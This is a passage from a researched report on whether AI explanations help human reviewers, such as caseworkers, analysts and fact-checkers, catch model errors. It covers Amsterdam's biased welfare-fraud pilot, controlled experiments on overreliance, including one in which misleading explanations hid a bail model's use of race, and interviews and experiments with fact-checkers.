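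In a pilot on live applications in the summer of 2023, the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. It also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, without being noticeably better at identifying those worth investigating. The threshold was probably too low, since more than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice. Raising the threshold could have reduced the number of investigations, but nobody could fully explain why the bias had reversed, even though they could read every curve in the model.

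Amsterdam ended the pilot that November, after spending an estimated €500,000 on it, plus €35,000 on consultants. Applications went back to the caseworkers. The city had found in its analysis that their decisions were biased against women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on bias among its staff but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

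## Controlled experiments: do explanations change how far people follow a model?

A human consultant always assessed the people Rotterdam's model flagged, and analysts at a monitoring organisation likewise review a classifier's alerts. This review protects people only if the reviewer overrules the model when it is wrong. Explanations are supposed to help reviewers do this. The husky and wolf study asked students only whether they trusted a classifier, but other experiments have observed whether people follow a model's answers.

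In most of these experiments, researchers randomly assign participants to groups and give every group the same kind of cases and the same model. The groups differ only in what else appears on the screen, such as highlighted words or a written reason. Since the researchers know the correct answers, they can count how often each group follows the model when it is right and when it is wrong.

### Counting right and wrong acceptances

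Suppose that analysts judge whether each of 100 reports describes an attack, and that a model suggests "yes" or "no" and is right about 80 of them. Without explanations, the analysts accept 85 per cent of its right answers and 60 per cent of its wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 92 per cent and 75 per cent. If $p$ is the share of cases the model gets right, and people accept a share $a$ of its right answers and a share $b$ of its wrong ones, then

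$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)(1-b)$$

because anyone who rejects a wrong yes-or-no answer is left with the right one. The counts in this invented example are averages over many analysts, so some are fractions:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 80 | 68 | 73.6 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | 12 | 15 |
| Model errors caught, of 20 | 8 | 5 |
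| Reports judged correctly, of 100 | 76 | 78.6 |

Accuracy rises by 2.6 points, so the organisation could truthfully say that explanations improved its decisions. But the analysts now catch five of the model's errors instead of eight. They accept the model's answers more readily, right or wrong, and this raises accuracy because the model is usually right. Accepting all 100 answers unread would have given 80 per cent accuracy, higher than either group achieved.

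With a weaker model, the same change in behaviour would lower accuracy. Explanations add 7 points to $a$ and 15 points to $b$, so they raise accuracy only if $0.07p > 0.15(1-p)$, meaning the model must be right more than about 68 per cent of the time. In the Darfur example, only 43 per cent of alerts were correct, even after a first model had picked out the settled tiles. Analysts who accepted those alerts at the rates above would judge 59 per cent of them correctly without explanations and 54 per cent with explanations. Real analysts would probably grow warier after so many false alarms.

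Acceptance rates have a flaw, which is that a person may agree with the model by coincidence. An analyst who would have misjudged a report anyway does not need a model to lead her astray. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them dealt with this by asking for an answer before showing the model's and letting people revise it afterwards. Ten used a measure called relative AI reliance, which covers cases where the person starts out wrong and the model is right:

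$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers that the person corrects}}{\text{all wrong first answers where the model is right}}$$

Its counterpart, relative self-reliance, covers cases where the person starts out right and the model is wrong:

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right first answers that the person keeps}}{\text{all right first answers where the model is wrong}}$$

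If the analysts in the example get 70 per cent of reports right on their own, whether the model is right or wrong, and never abandon an answer that the model shares, they start out wrong on 24 of the 80 reports that the model gets right. They correct 12 of these without explanations and 17.6 with them, so relative AI reliance rises from 50 to 73 per cent. They start out right on 14 of the 20 reports that the model gets wrong, and keep 8 of those answers without explanations and 5 with them, so relative self-reliance falls from 57 to 36 per cent. An explanation that improved people's judgement would raise at least one of these measures without lowering the other.

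### Why stated trust is a poor substitute

Nearly all of the 22 experiments also asked people how they felt about the model, which is easier than watching them use it. Raees and Papangelis argue that these ratings do not measure whether people rely on a model appropriately. Someone may trust a model because it tends to agree with them, or distrust it but have to use it anyway. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, whatever they think of it.

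*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) reports an experiment in which stated trust and behaviour moved in opposite directions. Participants labelled 15 tweets as offensive or inoffensive. They then labelled 15 "very similar" tweets, which were in fact the same ones, with a classifier's answers beside them. Some participants saw no explanation, some saw the four words that had decided the classifier's answer highlighted, and some saw four random words highlighted. The classifier was right 97, 76 or 3 per cent of the time, which made nine groups, with 286 valid participants in total.

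With the most accurate classifier, people who saw no explanation reported more trust (3.0 on a five-point scale) than people who saw highlighting, whether of random words or of the words that mattered to the classifier (2.7 for both). But they replaced a correct label with the classifier's wrong one in only 6 per cent of the cases where they could have, compared with 17 per cent for people who saw random words highlighted and 36 per cent for people who saw the words that mattered. The questionnaire alone would have suggested that highlighting made people more cautious.

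The behavioural figures are shaky, though. The classifier was so accurate that each participant had about one chance to follow it when it was wrong. Each group had about 32 people, so the gap between 6 and 36 per cent is a difference of roughly ten people. Papenmeier and colleagues themselves call the measure ambiguous and recommend validating it.

### Hotel reviews and random highlighting

Human rights monitors routinely have to distinguish genuine documents from fabricated ones. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019) tested people on a simple version of this task, using reviews of Chicago hotels. Half of the reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid writers had invented the other half. A linear model that weighted individual words classified 87 per cent of them correctly. Each group had 80 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who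 judged 20 reviews each and earned a bonus for every correct answer.

| What participants saw with the review | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The model's answer | 61.9% |
| The answer and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| The answer and its ten most heavily weighted words, highlighted | 72.5% |
| The answer and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

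Highlighting added more than ten points to accuracy, which looks like a success for explanations. But participants who saw the highlighted words followed the model's answer 78.7 per cent of the time. Using $a$ and $b$ as before, the two published figures give

$$0.87a + 0.13b = 0.787, \qquad 0.87a + 0.13(1-b) = 0.725$$

and so $a \approx 0.79$ and $b \approx 0.74$. Participants accepted 79 per cent of the model's right answers and 74 per cent of its wrong ones. They could hardly tell the two apart, and Lai and Tan likewise found no statistically significant difference for this group. Accuracy rose mainly because people who were guessing deferred more often to a model that wasn't.

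To test whether the content of the explanation mattered, the researchers highlighted the same number of words at random for another group. These participants followed the model 73.4 per cent of the time, significantly more than people who saw its answer without highlighting. Genuine highlights increased this further, so the choice of words did matter, but much of the effect came from highlighting any words at all.

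Accuracy statements had a similar effect. Participants who were told that the model was only 50 per cent accurate, no better than a coin toss, still followed it more than those who were told nothing about its accuracy. The effect almost disappeared when the statement added that the model was correct "5 out of 10 times". A monitor could easily apply this by telling analysts that 15 of every 100 alerts are correct instead of quoting a precision of 15 per cent.

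### A flat with three bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether it helps people to read the weights of an interpretable model. In four experiments, 3,800 participants recruited online estimated the prices of flats in New York with help from a linear model. Some saw the model with its weights and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two facts about the flat or eight, but the researchers rounded the predictions and chose flats so that nearly every prediction was the same in both versions.

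The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those who saw the two-fact formula were much better at guessing the model's predictions than those who saw the eight-fact black box, and said they were slightly more confident in the model. But both groups' final estimates were equally far from the model's predictions. On ordinary flats, people's estimates were more accurate with a model than without one, but would have been more accurate still if they had copied the model's answer.

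The last flat was chosen so that the formula would overprice it. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of how many people could live there. Participants who could see the formula had the cause of the error on the screen, yet they corrected the inflated price less than those who saw a black box. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, gave the same result.

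The researchers suspected that the weights distracted people from the flat itself, so in the fourth experiment they added a note that pointed out unusual flats. With the note, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. People had apparently overlooked the bathrooms rather than trusted the formula too much. For a monitor, this suggests that a plain warning such as "this village lies on a flood plain, unlike those in the training data" could be more useful than a display of the model's weights.

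For estimates on a scale, reliance is a matter of degree. The third experiment used a measure called weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the person's first estimate, $m$ the model's prediction and $u_2$ the revised estimate. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice did not differ meaningfully between people who saw the two-fact formula and people who saw the eight-fact black box.

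The experiments tested whether people would notice a model's error using a single invented flat, which always came last. They therefore show that readable weights can distract people from a rare error of this sort, but provide little evidence about errors that appear more often and leave a visible pattern.

### When people are as good as the model

In both the hotel review and flat price experiments, the model was far better than the participants, and this makes explanations look good. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) collects eight studies in which explanations had improved people's results, and in all eight the model would have done better alone. For flat prices, the average error was $331,000 for people without help, $232,000 for people with the model and $200,000 for the model by itself. When the model is this much better than people, anything that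 makes them defer to it more will raise accuracy, including random highlighting.

Bansal and colleagues therefore selected cases on which the model was about as accurate as the participants. Copying the model would not make participants more accurate on average, so they could only improve by telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. Some saw only the model's answer and its confidence, while others also saw explanations from the model or from human experts.

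On all three tasks, people working with the model did better than either alone, but explanations did not significantly improve on simply showing the model's confidence. They often made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Explanations by experts did not solve this problem either, so the quality of the software that generates explanations can't be the whole reason for it.

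A smaller pilot with beer reviews suggests a partial remedy. When the screen highlighted the words that supported the model's answer, people accepted more of its wrong answers. Also highlighting words for the opposite answer, in another colour, weakened this effect, but overall accuracy was lower than with one-sided highlighting. With one-sided highlighting, someone who sees only the praise at the start of a review may stop reading before the complaint at the end. Grad-CAM is also one-sided by design, since it sets the evidence against an answer to zero.

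The researchers then tried explaining both answers only when the model was unsure. This seemed to shift people's agreement with the model in the right direction, but it did not significantly improve their accuracy compared with other explanations.

### Written reasons from a language model

These experiments used simple classifiers, whereas many analysts now get answers from a language model that justifies them in fluent prose. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, tested this kind of help with GPT-4, a 2023 model that newer ones have since overtaken. Participants judged whether a tutor had praised a pupil effectively, for example by crediting effort instead of talent. Of the 95 participants, 47 were trained tutors and 48 did not have that background. Each person judged 20 cases on each of five versions of the screen, and GPT-4's answer was wrong in four of every 20. The table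 gives the share of those four cases in which people chose GPT-4's wrong answer.

| What participants saw | Tutors | Others |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 52% | 54% |
| GPT-4's answer | 66% | 76% |
| The answer with highlighted phrases | 65% | 79% |
| The answer with a written reason | 75% | 80% |
| The answer with both | 72% | 84% |

Written reasons significantly increased overreliance, but highlighting did not. The reasons also made people less likely to reject correct answers. Neither kind of explanation had a significant effect on accuracy, but both made people slower. A case took about six or seven seconds with only the answer on screen, and ten to twelve with a written reason.

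In the first row, people who received no advice still made the same mistake as GPT-4 in about half the cases it got wrong, so a shared mistake doesn't by itself show reliance. They erred in only about a quarter of the other cases, so the cases GPT-4 got wrong were also harder for people. The earlier example was optimistic because it assumed that analysts did equally well whether or not the model was right. Reviewers catch fewer of a model's mistakes when they tend to err on the same cases.

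Chen and colleagues conclude that experienced tutors often overrode correct advice and so gained less from it. That may be right, but the tutors did no better than the other participants when neither group had advice (70 and 71 per cent correct), so the comparison doesn't clearly test the effect of expertise. The researchers also made sure GPT-4 was right on the first five cases so that participants wouldn't lose confidence early, which probably encouraged everyone to follow its advice.

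### When checking is worth the effort

So far explanations have mostly made people more compliant. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that this is not inevitable. In their view, people decide strategically whether to engage with an explanation, weighing the effort of working on the task against the costs and benefits of following the model. The researchers varied these costs and benefits in a series of studies in which participants looked for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI. They found that explanations reduced overreliance under some conditions.

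The argument is easy to put into numbers. Let $q$ be the chance, as the analyst sees it, that the model is wrong, $d$ the chance that a check would reveal the error, $V$ the value of avoiding it and $c$ the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile if

$$q \, d \, V > c$$

Suppose an analyst thinks the model is wrong one time in five, a check would catch 80 per cent of errors, and avoiding a false entry in the database is worth an hour of work. The left-hand side is $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 60 = 9.6$ minutes. If a check takes 15 minutes, the analyst will accept the answer without checking. An explanation that points to the relevant paragraph in a long file might cut the check to five minutes, which would make it worth doing.

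But the same explanation can make the model seem more reliable. If the analyst comes to believe that the model is wrong only one time in twenty, the left-hand side falls to 2.4 minutes and even a five-minute check no longer seems worthwhile. Whether an explanation increases or reduces overreliance depends on which change is larger. Highlighted words in a hotel review do little to make checking easier, since the reader still doesn't know whether the writer stayed there. A route drawn through a maze helps more, because anyone can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall.

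Raising the stakes also makes checking worthwhile, even without an explanation. If an error would waste ten hours, the left-hand side becomes 96 minutes, far more than the 15 minutes the check takes. Raees and Papangelis similarly argue that people are less likely to over-rely on a system when writing to their boss than when judging the tone of a tweet.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

Another approach is to design the screen or procedure to push people to reason for themselves, for example by requiring them to decide before they see the model's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested such features, called cognitive forcing functions, and found that they reduced overreliance significantly more than simply showing explanations did.

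Participants did not enjoy it, and the researchers found that people tended to perform better with the systems they trusted and liked less. A monitoring organisation that chose its software by asking staff which version they preferred could easily choose the version that lets the most errors through.

Forcing people to think helped most among those with a high "need for cognition", psychologists' term for how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. These people already gain most from demanding software in other settings. A reviewer who dislikes effortful thinking would therefore probably benefit less, and that reviewer's alerts may most need a second review.

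The flat-price studies offer some independent support. In the third experiment, participants estimated the price of every flat before they learned that a model existed. Those who later saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than participants who saw it in the first two experiments. Because this comparison is between separate experiments rather than randomly assigned groups within one, other differences could have contributed.

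Most recent experiments ask people for their own answer before showing them the model's, because they need that first answer to measure reliance. If thinking first makes people more careful, people in an office where the model's answer is on the screen from the start may follow wrong answers more often than these experiments suggest.

Monitors can adopt this practice without new technology. An analyst could mark a satellite tile as burned or intact before seeing the model's score, which would add a few seconds per tile. Reading a 200-page case file in full without the model's help would cancel the time the model saves, so an organisation might require this only for findings it plans to publish.

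### Trust in a misleading explanation

Thinking carefully about an explanation helps little if the explanation misdescribes the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, tested this with 41 law students who knew at least something about bail decisions. The model predicted whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime, and it used race and gender, which the students had said such a model must not do. Because the model was a readable set of rules, the researchers could show it directly to one group, and only 9.1 per cent of that group said they would trust it enough to put it into use.

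The other groups saw explanations of the same model instead. When the explanation mentioned race and gender, 10 per cent of students trusted the model. Two misleading explanations left these out, and 70 per cent of the students shown one and 88 per cent of those shown the other trusted the model. All the explanations matched the model's prediction for more than 97 per cent of defendants. High agreement with a model's outputs therefore does not make an explanation faithful, and a monitor should not accept an agreement figure from an authority as proof that the explanation is honest.

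The groups had about ten people each, so 9.1 per cent was probably one student in 11. The percentages are very imprecise, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance. The study measured stated trust, not reliance, but this matters less here than elsewhere because the question was whether to adopt the model at all. Regulators and city councils face the same question, often with only the developer's account as evidence.

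Another six students could explore several explanations of the model, and only one of the six students trusted it. The group is too small to prove much, but the result fits the Rotterdam case, where reporters learned most from tests they had chosen themselves.

### Why the results conflict

Raees and Papangelis found no consistent effect across their 22 experiments. The method tested was reported to improve appropriate reliance in seven, worsen it in five, and have no clear effect in six. The successful methods included forced thinking and second opinions. Highlighting important features and showing similar examples, the two most common kinds of explanation, showed no effect. This tally is only a rough guide because it counts small studies as much as large ones and mixes very different methods.

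The studies disagree partly because researchers measure different things. As the invented example shows, researchers who report only accuracy may find a success where those who count overreliance find a failure. Task difficulty also matters. People who lack the skill for a task tend to rely on the model more as the task gets harder, and participants in the hotel study were guessing. The husky and wolf study was easier, since anyone could recognise snow as a bad reason.

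Expertise could help people recognise less obvious bad reasons, but it can also make them dismiss good advice, as the tutors may have done. There is little evidence on experts, since 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or online workers, and nearly half set tasks unrelated to what their participants knew. The next section describes a 2026 experiment on fact-checking, which is closer to the work of monitors.

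The stakes also differ. Lai and Tan paid five cents a review plus a small bonus, which gave participants little reason to check carefully. An analyst preparing evidence for a war crimes trial has far more reason to check and would probably rely on the model less. But the same analyst may behave much like an online worker when sorting thousands of alerts, so the experiments are probably a better guide to routine screening than to the final review of evidence.

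Almost all these measures also depend on an answer being either right or wrong. A language model's summary of a witness statement may be right about the date and place but wrong about who fired. Ibrahim and colleagues give such partly correct outputs as one reason older measures of overreliance do not fit language models well. A monitor could split the summary into claims and record whether the analyst accepted each one.

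### Testing explanations in an office

Because the results depend so much on the task and the people, an organisation can learn more from a trial with its own analysts than from the average of other people's experiments. It needs a set of past cases with answers it is sure of, including some the model got wrong. Analysts judge each case, see the model's answer and can then revise their own. A random half of the cases come with an explanation. The organisation then compares how many wrong answers analysts accepted, and how many right answers they rejected, with and without an explanation.

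The main obstacle is the number of cases. Suppose the organisation wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in overreliance from $b_1 = 0.60$ to $b_2 = 0.75$, as in the invented example. With $\bar b$ as the average of the two, the usual formula for comparing two proportions gives

$$n \approx \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar b(1-\bar b)} + 0.84\sqrt{b_1(1-b_1)+b_2(1-b_2)}\right)^2}{(b_2-b_1)^2} \approx 152$$

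That is 152 judgements of wrong answers with explanations and another 152 without. If the model is wrong in one case out of five, four analysts would have to judge 380 cases each. This would take each analyst a little over three hours at half a minute per satellite tile, or 95 hours at 15 minutes per case file, which few small organisations could spare. The number needed is somewhat higher, because the formula treats every judgement as independent, and one analyst who trusts the model too readily can account for many of the errors.

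## Fact-checkers: a model's reasons compared with the underlying evidence

Organisations that can't afford their own trial can learn from people who do similar work. Professional fact-checkers are probably the closest group that researchers have studied in any depth. They choose a public claim, look for evidence, reach a verdict and publish an account of how they reached it. A monitor who verifies a report of an attack follows much the same steps, often with the same kinds of software for working out where a photograph was taken or detecting a faked video.

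The differences mostly make the monitor's work harder. A fact-checker can usually publish her sources, but a monitor who names a witness to a massacre may endanger the witness. A fact-checker can use official statistics to settle a claim about migration, whereas the only records of deaths in a prison may belong to the government that runs it. That government will also look for mistakes in whatever the monitor publishes. Fact-checkers also abandon claims for lack of information and come under political pressure, but their problems are milder.

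### What fact-checkers want to know

For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents in June and July 2024. Most didn't care how a tool picked out social media claims worth checking, because a bad suggestion does little harm. They wanted more explanation from tools that find evidence, and the most from tools that give a verdict.

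The fact-checkers insisted on primary sources as evidence, such as court documents, raw data and original recordings. One avoided citing news articles because they already contain someone's interpretation. But automated fact-checking systems tend to rely on news articles, Wikipedia and earlier fact-checks, partly because primary sources are harder for software to process.

The fact-checkers also wanted other people to be able to repeat their steps. A Polish fact-checker said readers should be able to trace the whole analysis, down to the page of the database. Some avoided paid software because their readers could not use it to repeat the check. But the published steps are tidier than the research behind them, and interviewees admitted that their articles leave some of it out. A good fact-check therefore lets readers reach the verdict themselves, though it does not fully record how its author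 reached it.

Confidence scores annoyed several of the fact-checkers. "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" asked one. Another said a bare percentage would make him more sceptical, but he would welcome a score that came with a reason, such as only 70 per cent because the scientist behind a report had often had papers retracted. Half of the interviewees ran the same item through several tools and compared the answers, which helps only if the tools don't share weaknesses.

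Seven of the ten wanted to know where a tool came from, and especially what data its makers had trained it on. A Nigerian journalist had found that most tools could not understand his accent, which a description of the training recordings might have revealed in advance. Technical documentation was less welcome. One tool linked to a 20-page paper on deep learning, and an American journalist praised this openness but could not understand the paper. She would rather have read that the tool had searched a person's tweets from the past 12 months and filtered them by certain keywords.

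The fact-checkers disagreed about whether an explanation must be faithful to how the tool works. Three would accept an unfaithful explanation if it was easy to pass on to readers. The American journalist worried that such an explanation might describe a made-up method. A monitor who expects to testify has reason to share her worry, because a witness who repeated a made-up method would mislead the court.

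### What highlighted words leave out

Warren and colleagues found that existing explanation methods only partly match these needs. Feature attribution, one of the most common, only divides up a score and therefore starts too late for many of the fact-checkers' questions:

| What fact-checkers wanted to know | What a feature attribution gives them |
|---|---|
| Which sources the tool searched, and how | Nothing, since it covers only the documents that reached the model |
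| Which passage supports the verdict | Highlighted words, which may include the passage |
| Why the tool is unsure | Shares of a score, but no reason to doubt a source |
| What information is missing | Nothing |
| What data the makers trained it on | Nothing |

Even in the second row, the match is approximate. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Copenhagen, gives a fact-checking example of the problem with "detained" and "journalist". If the name "Rodney" appears in both a claim and a document, highlighting it twice doesn't show the reader that the match supported the verdict. Some newer methods instead mark pairs of passages, one from the claim and one from the evidence, and label whether they agree, which is closer to how a fact-checker compares documents.

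No kind of highlighting can make up for a poor search. If a tool searched only a ministry's press releases, a perfectly faithful explanation would show only that the press releases led to its verdict. Searching well is also hard. Professional journalists who tried one verdict tool judged that it had classified only 59 per cent of claims accurately and that 58 per cent of the evidence sentences it retrieved were relevant. Current systems would probably do better, but a monitor would still need to know which sources they had searched.

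### Checking the answer instead of following the reasoning

Fact-checkers mostly wanted explanations so that they could check a verdict for themselves. Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally, in *In Search of Verifiability*, that an explanation helps a person make a decision with a model's advice only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. They consider it largely irrelevant how faithfully the explanation describes the model's reasoning.

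The maze study in the previous section is their main example, since a route is slow to find but quick to check. Many mathematical problems are like this. It may take a very long time to find out whether three colours are enough to colour a network so that no two connected points match, but checking a finished colouring only requires looking at each connection once. Most explanations, such as the highlighted words in the hotel reviews, can't be checked this way.

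Suppose a person can always tell whether the model's answer is right, and works out the answer alone when it is wrong. If the model is right in a share $m$ of cases and the person alone in a share $h$, then together they reach

$$\text{accuracy} = m + (1-m)\,h$$

In Fok and Weld's example, the model is right only 10 per cent of the time and the person 80 per cent, but together they are right 82 per cent of the time. Even a very inaccurate model can help slightly when its answers are easy to check, because the person loses only the time it takes to reject its mistakes.

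To support the argument, Fok and Weld sort 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies, counting each task in a study separately. In the five tests where the explanation let people verify the model's answer, people working with the model did better than either the people or the model alone. Twenty-one of the other 24 showed no such gain. The remaining three did, but people also gained when they saw only the model's answer and its confidence.

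The split is suspiciously clean. Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and they were sorting published studies whose results they could read. They could easily have concluded, in good faith, that an explanation was checkable because it had worked. The argument would be stronger if people who hadn't seen the results had done the sorting.

They limit the argument to decisions about single cases, and accept that faithful explanations may be useful for debugging or auditing a model. The husky and wolf study is an example of this use. Seeing that the classifier relied on snow was an excellent reason not to use it, though it didn't show whether any particular animal was a wolf.

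Forecasts don't fit well either. An analyst can't use an explanation to verify that a district's residents will flee next month, because the outcome also depends on information that neither the analyst nor the model has. Fok and Weld use such cases to criticise the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which depends on whether the model turns out to be right. If two districts have identical records and only one empties, the same decision counts as appropriate in one and inappropriate in the other. They instead ask whether the analyst followed the model when it was more likely than the analyst to be right. This is fairer for forecasts, but it requires good figures on how often the analyst and the model are each right.

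### A check that works in one direction

Fok and Weld also concede that some answers are easier to check than others. If a proposed route through a maze crosses a wall, that route is wrong, but the maze may still have a way out. Human rights monitors will often face this problem. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model searches 1,000 witness statements, 100 of which mention torture, and cites the passage whenever it finds a mention. It finds 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags 45 of the other 900.

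An analyst who spends one minute on each cited passage can check all 125 alerts in about two hours. If she makes no mistakes, she removes the 45 false ones and precision rises from 64 to 100 per cent. Recall stays at 80 per cent because the 20 missed statements are among the 875 for which the model answered "no", and there is no passage to cite for a "no". She would have to read all 875, or a random sample of them, to find out what the model had missed.

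The citation also shows only that a witness said something, and the analyst still has to decide whether the witness was right. Fok and Weld's example of a checkable text is a passage that answers a factual question, and they specify that the passage must come from a trusted source.

### An experiment with the evidence one click away

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested explanations with people who could check the evidence themselves. They gave 208 crowdworkers, all native English speakers, eight claims each from professional fact-checking websites. A mid-sized language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, had judged each claim using two documents. The researchers chose the claims so that half of the model's verdicts were wrong.

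Every participant saw the claim, the verdict and a certainty score, and could open both documents with a click. One group of 69 also saw a sentence restating the verdict and score. Another 69 saw a written explanation of the verdict, and 70 saw one of the model's uncertainty. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the model's prediction or do more research.

One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as went into building it. The model classified the claim as false. According to the verdict explanation, the claim distorted a quotation, which originally said that a well-placed windmill could generate that much energy in three years or less. A participant could open the document and check this. The uncertainty explanation was more confusing because it quoted a headline denying the claim as evidence against it, then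 counted a fragment of the same headline as support for it.

| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the prediction when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used the prediction when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Opened every document | 57% | 55% | 83% |
| Named evidence as a basis for the decision | 71% | 65% | 68% |
| Stated trust, on a scale from 10 to 50 | 33.9 | 33.4 | 32.0 |

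Explanations had no significant effect on how often people used the model's predictions or how much they trusted the model. But people given a written explanation were much less likely to open every document. All but three of the 208 participants opened at least one. In earlier experiments by Kim and colleagues, where the sources were behind web links, only 10 to 28 per cent of people clicked the links.

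The experiment gives no ordinary accuracy figure because "do more research" isn't a verdict. If using a right prediction and holding back a wrong one both count as good decisions, the figures work out to 68 per cent good decisions with verdict explanations, 70 per cent with uncertainty explanations and 69 per cent with neither. People still rated verdict explanations as more useful than the bare restatement.

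The certainty scores show why fact-checkers find such numbers baffling. Warren and colleagues based them on entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spread its probability over three labels (true, false and not enough information):

$$u = -\sum_i P_i \log P_i$$

The model's certainty about the windmill claim was 31 per cent. This can't be the probability it gave to "false", because the most likely of three labels must have at least a third. If 0 per cent certainty means an even split and 100 per cent means one label has all the probability, a model that gave 73 per cent to "false", 17 to "true" and 10 to "not enough information" would have a certainty of 31 per cent. In that case, a participant could easily have thought the model rated the claim more likely true than false, when it gave "false" more than four times the probability of "true".

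### How much credit the evidence deserves

Participants used correct predictions about twice as often as incorrect ones, whereas people in the hotel review experiment hardly distinguished between the two. Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence enabled people to evaluate the model successfully. This is plausible, and many participants described using the evidence this way, but the experiment can't show how much difference the evidence made because every group had access to it. The claims may have been easier to judge than the hotel reviews. Participants could also easily avoid a decision by choosing "Do more research", since they didn't have to do the research.

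The experiment is also weak evidence that written explanations are harmless. People who read verdict explanations accepted wrong predictions 4 percentage points more often than people who had no explanation. A rough calculation that treats every judgement as independent gives a range of −4 to +12 points for the true difference. The experiment used only eight claims, so a single confusing one could also have shifted the averages.

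The paper's correlations between trust in the system and use of its predictions can't all be right. Across all participants, those who trusted the system more also used its predictions more, with a correlation of 0.43. But the paper reports a negative correlation within each of the three groups. Pooling the groups couldn't turn a negative relationship into a clearly positive one, because they had almost the same average trust and used the predictions about equally often. The paper also reports that people with less trust in the system used the evidence more. Participants' comments support this, but somebody should recheck the figures before an organisation relies on them.

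The results give mixed support to Fok and Weld's argument. The verdict explanations pointed to passages that people could check, but people who read the explanations decided no better than people who had only the documents. Fok and Weld could reply that making a decision with less effort is also a gain, and that people with explanations reached equally good decisions after opening fewer documents. But those people may not have spent less effort overall, since they also had the explanations to read.

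A trial version of the task suggests another interpretation. Participants judged for themselves whether each claim was true, and the first three concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the model. Warren and colleagues then changed the question and added the time limit to draw attention back to the model. When the evidence is two short texts, reading them takes hardly more effort than checking the model's verdict against them. The verdict then adds little, and the useful part of the system is the part that found the documents.

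A harder problem for the argument is that a verdict can be wrong even when every quotation in its explanation checks out. Suppose a model concludes that a protest was violent and cites three police reports in support. An analyst can verify each citation in a minute, but the explanation omits the 12 witness statements that describe a peaceful march. Warren and colleagues warn that cherry-picked evidence could be very persuasive, especially when documents are longer or more complex than the ones they used. To guard against this, an analyst needs a faithful account of at least what the system searched and what it left out. She can ignore how the model weighed its words, as Fok and Weld argue, but faithfulness matters more than they claim.

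Sun asks separately whether an explanation reflects the model's computation, whether people find it understandable and whether it helps them reach their goal. The thesis, submitted in July 2026, uses the experiment to address the third question. Sun concludes from the wider research that no single form of explanation or measure of quality is sufficient for every task. A monitor could ask the same three questions when choosing software, since a supplier's demonstration usually shows only whether people find the explanations understandable.

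### Why many projects have no explanations at all

People who build tools for social causes often leave out explanation methods. Okolo and Lin (2024), in *Explainable AI in Practice*, interviewed 12 of them in May and June 2023. Most were university researchers, and their projects in Africa, Asia and Latin America included detecting crop disease, predicting poaching and deciding who should receive humanitarian aid. All 12 thought explanation methods would help their work, but only three used them. Some others said they used explanation methods but couldn't name one.

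The reasons they gave were that they lacked expertise in the methods, few tools fitted easily into their work, and explanations were not a priority for their projects. Some also doubted that explanations would help the people who used their systems, such as officials and bankers with little experience of AI. Language models have since made it easy to add a written explanation to almost anything, so the lack of tools is probably less of an obstacle now, but checking whether the explanation is faithful still takes expertise.

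Those who had tried the methods disagreed about their value. One researcher, who studied gender bias in translation involving Ugandan languages, found that LIME and SHAP missed too much of how the languages work. Another, who worked on humanitarian aid, considered explanations effective because they gave policymakers a general sense of how the algorithm worked, though she didn't expect them to understand how it decided whether a particular person was eligible. Her explanations may have helped policymakers decide whether to adopt the system, but would not have helped anyone check whether it had wrongly turned down a particular family.

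Several builders thought it was more important for users to understand the data than the model, which is close to what the fact-checkers said about training data. This helps small organisations, because they can describe their data without an explanation method.

### From crowdworkers to human rights monitors

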